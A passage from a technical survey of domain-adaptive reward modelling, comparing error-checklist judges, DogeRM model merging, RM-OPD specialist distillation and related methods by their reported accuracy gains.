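A language model can also use a few hundred labelled solutions to describe a domain's typical mistakes. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) give a language model incorrect solutions along with the right answers and ask it what went wrong. For each error, the model writes a short description, a keyword and instructions for recognizing the error elsewhere. In the first experiment, this produced about 250 checklist items per domain.

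To judge a new solution, a language model picks the keywords that apply, then checks the items filed under them. The model marks the solution as wrong if any item matches. Because the method changes no weights, the model's performance in other domains stays the same.

The checklists improved the detection of wrong solutions in coding, mathematics and chemical engineering, but the judge also rejected more correct ones. Such errors are likely when a single match is enough to reject a solution. If 20 items apply to a correct solution and each has an independent 2% chance of a false match, the solution passes only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), and with 40 items, 45% of the time.

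Weir and colleagues then trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, rewarding it with the verdicts of a judge that used a checklist made from 200 wrong solutions. The policy solved 15.2% of 340 mathematics problems, compared with 10.5% when the judge had no checklist. A policy rewarded from an answer key solved 16.1%, about three problems more than the checklist policy. However, all three policies had first trained on about 1,600 worked solutions, so the whole procedure needed far more than 200 labelled problems. The checklist reward worked best with a penalty for very short reasoning, which may account for some of the gain.

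### Merging a reward model with a domain expert

Merging a reward model with a language model trained on a subject can add knowledge of that subject without any new preference pairs. In *DogeRM*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) merged a reward model with models fine-tuned on mathematics or code, all descended from Llama 2 7B. They averaged the weights of the matching layers, giving the math or code model a share of 35% and the reward model 65%. They averaged the word embeddings in the same way, but a token found in only one model kept its own embedding. They kept the reward model's scoring layer unchanged.

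Merging a reward model with MAmmoTH, a mathematics model, raised its accuracy on RewardBench mathematics from 68.2% to 85.2% and on code from 78.9% to 84.1%. Accuracy fell slightly in other categories, by 2.9 points on Chat Hard and 0.8 on Safety. When the merged model chose among 16 solutions to grade-school problems, it chose correctly 40.5% of the time, up from 35.3% before merging.

Merging raised a Mistral-based reward model's RewardBench mathematics score from 55.0% to 85.0%, but it raised the model's accuracy in choosing among 16 solutions by only 2.4 points. Some of the RewardBench gain may not reflect better judgment of mathematics, because a reward model can rank the benchmark's mathematics pairs by style alone.

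### Combining specialists in one generative model

When several domains have plenty of labelled pairs, training on all of them together can make them interfere with each other. *RM-OPD*, for example, used reinforcement learning on mathematics to train a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model's RewardBench mathematics score rose from 86.6% to 96.4%, but its Safety score fell from 71.9% to 68.9%.

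The proposed remedy starts by training a separate generative reward model for each of mathematics, code and safety. A student model then writes its own judgments, and the specialist for that domain evaluates every token:

signal = ln(specialist's probability of the token / student's probability of the token).

If the student assigns the word "incorrect" a probability of 0.2 and the specialist assigns it 0.6, the signal is ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.10, and training makes the word more likely. If the specialist assigns it 0.05 instead, the signal is −1.39 and training makes the word less likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only the final verdict, so careful reasoning and a lucky guess can earn the same reward.

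Mathematics judgments made up 63% of the student's tokens and safety judgments only 15%, so the method reweights the domains. Removing this step lowered average accuracy by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 points on safety, but barely changed it on mathematics. Adding safety to the training mix lowered the student's mathematics accuracy by 1.0 point, compared with 3.0 points under ordinary mixed training.

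The DeepSeek-based student averaged 79.5% over 12 test sets, about the same as the three specialists on their own domains (79.1%). A student built on Qwen2.5 scored 69.1% on the mathematics and safety parts of RewardBench 2, compared with 61.6% for mixed training and 73.8% for the specialists.

Results were mixed on creative writing, which was not one of the three training domains. On RMB, another reward-model benchmark, the student was better than the model from mixed training at picking the best of several responses (52.3% against 47.0%) but worse at picking the better of two (65.0% against 67.7%). If the model judged each item once, these percentages fit tests of about 150 items and 250 pairs. The differences would then be about eight items and seven pairs, too few to show that the method helps or harms judgments of creative writing.

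### Comparison with tuning on a few target pairs

The table shows one or two results for each method. The gains aren't directly comparable, because the backbones, tests and baselines differ.

| Method | Needed from the new domain | Test | Baseline | Baseline accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | Nothing | HHH-Alignment | Ordinary training, 40,000 pairs | 70.3% | 8.4 |
| ANCHOR | Nothing | 12 shifts between helpfulness datasets | Plain training on the same labels | 66.5% | 1.6 |
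| Prompt-free gaps | Nothing | RewardBench | Ordinary training, 300,000 pairs | 72% | 10 |
| DIAL | Unlabelled text | Translated Reddit answers | Source only | 62.1% | 4.0 |
| DIAL | Unlabelled text and ten labelled examples | Safety pairs | Ten labelled examples | 84.5% | 7.5 |
| Error checklists | 200 wrong solutions with answers | Policy's accuracy in mathematics | Judge without a checklist | 10.5% | 4.7 |
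| DogeRM | Expert model and a small validation set | RewardBench mathematics | Reward model before merging | 68.2% | 17.0 |
| DogeRM | Expert model and a small validation set | Best of 16, grade-school mathematics | Reward model before merging | 35.3% | 5.2 |
| RM-OPD | Labelled pairs for each specialist (74,000 in total) | RewardBench 2, mathematics and safety | Mixed training | 68.6% | 6.1 |

Only the studies of DIAL and DogeRM include plain fine-tuning on a few pairs from the target domain as a baseline. In the DIAL study, fine-tuning on ten labelled safety examples gave 84.5% accuracy, and adding 130,000 unlabelled examples raised it to 92.0%. The second figure varied from 85% to 97% depending on which ten examples the researchers labelled.

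Lin and colleagues needed a small labelled set to choose the expert's share of the merge, so they also tried fine-tuning the reward model on such a set. The model's RewardBench mathematics score rose only from 68.2% to 68.7%, far less than with merging. The published percentages imply that the labelled mathematics set had only about 32 pairs. One pass in batches of eight gives about four updates, and the learning rate was very low, so this was a weak test of fine-tuning.

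Larger target sets can give much better results. With between a few hundred and 1,000 target pairs, the models in Clymer et al. and Razin et al. scored close to 100% on many tests, while Mass Mean Shift, which used only source data, scored far lower. But Razin et al.'s mathematics-trained models were no better than chance on ordinary chat, whereas merging lowered DogeRM's score by about three points at most in any section.

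A developer would probably mix new pairs into the original training data to avoid losing accuracy in the old domain. Wu and Choudhury tested this on legal advice in Korean. Adding labelled Korean pairs to the English ones worked better than DIAL with unlabelled Korean text, but DIAL caught up as the Korean data grew. Unlabelled text is therefore most useful when it is plentiful and the two domains share a standard. When the standard may differ, even a small labelled set is safer, because it can show which responses people in the new domain prefer.
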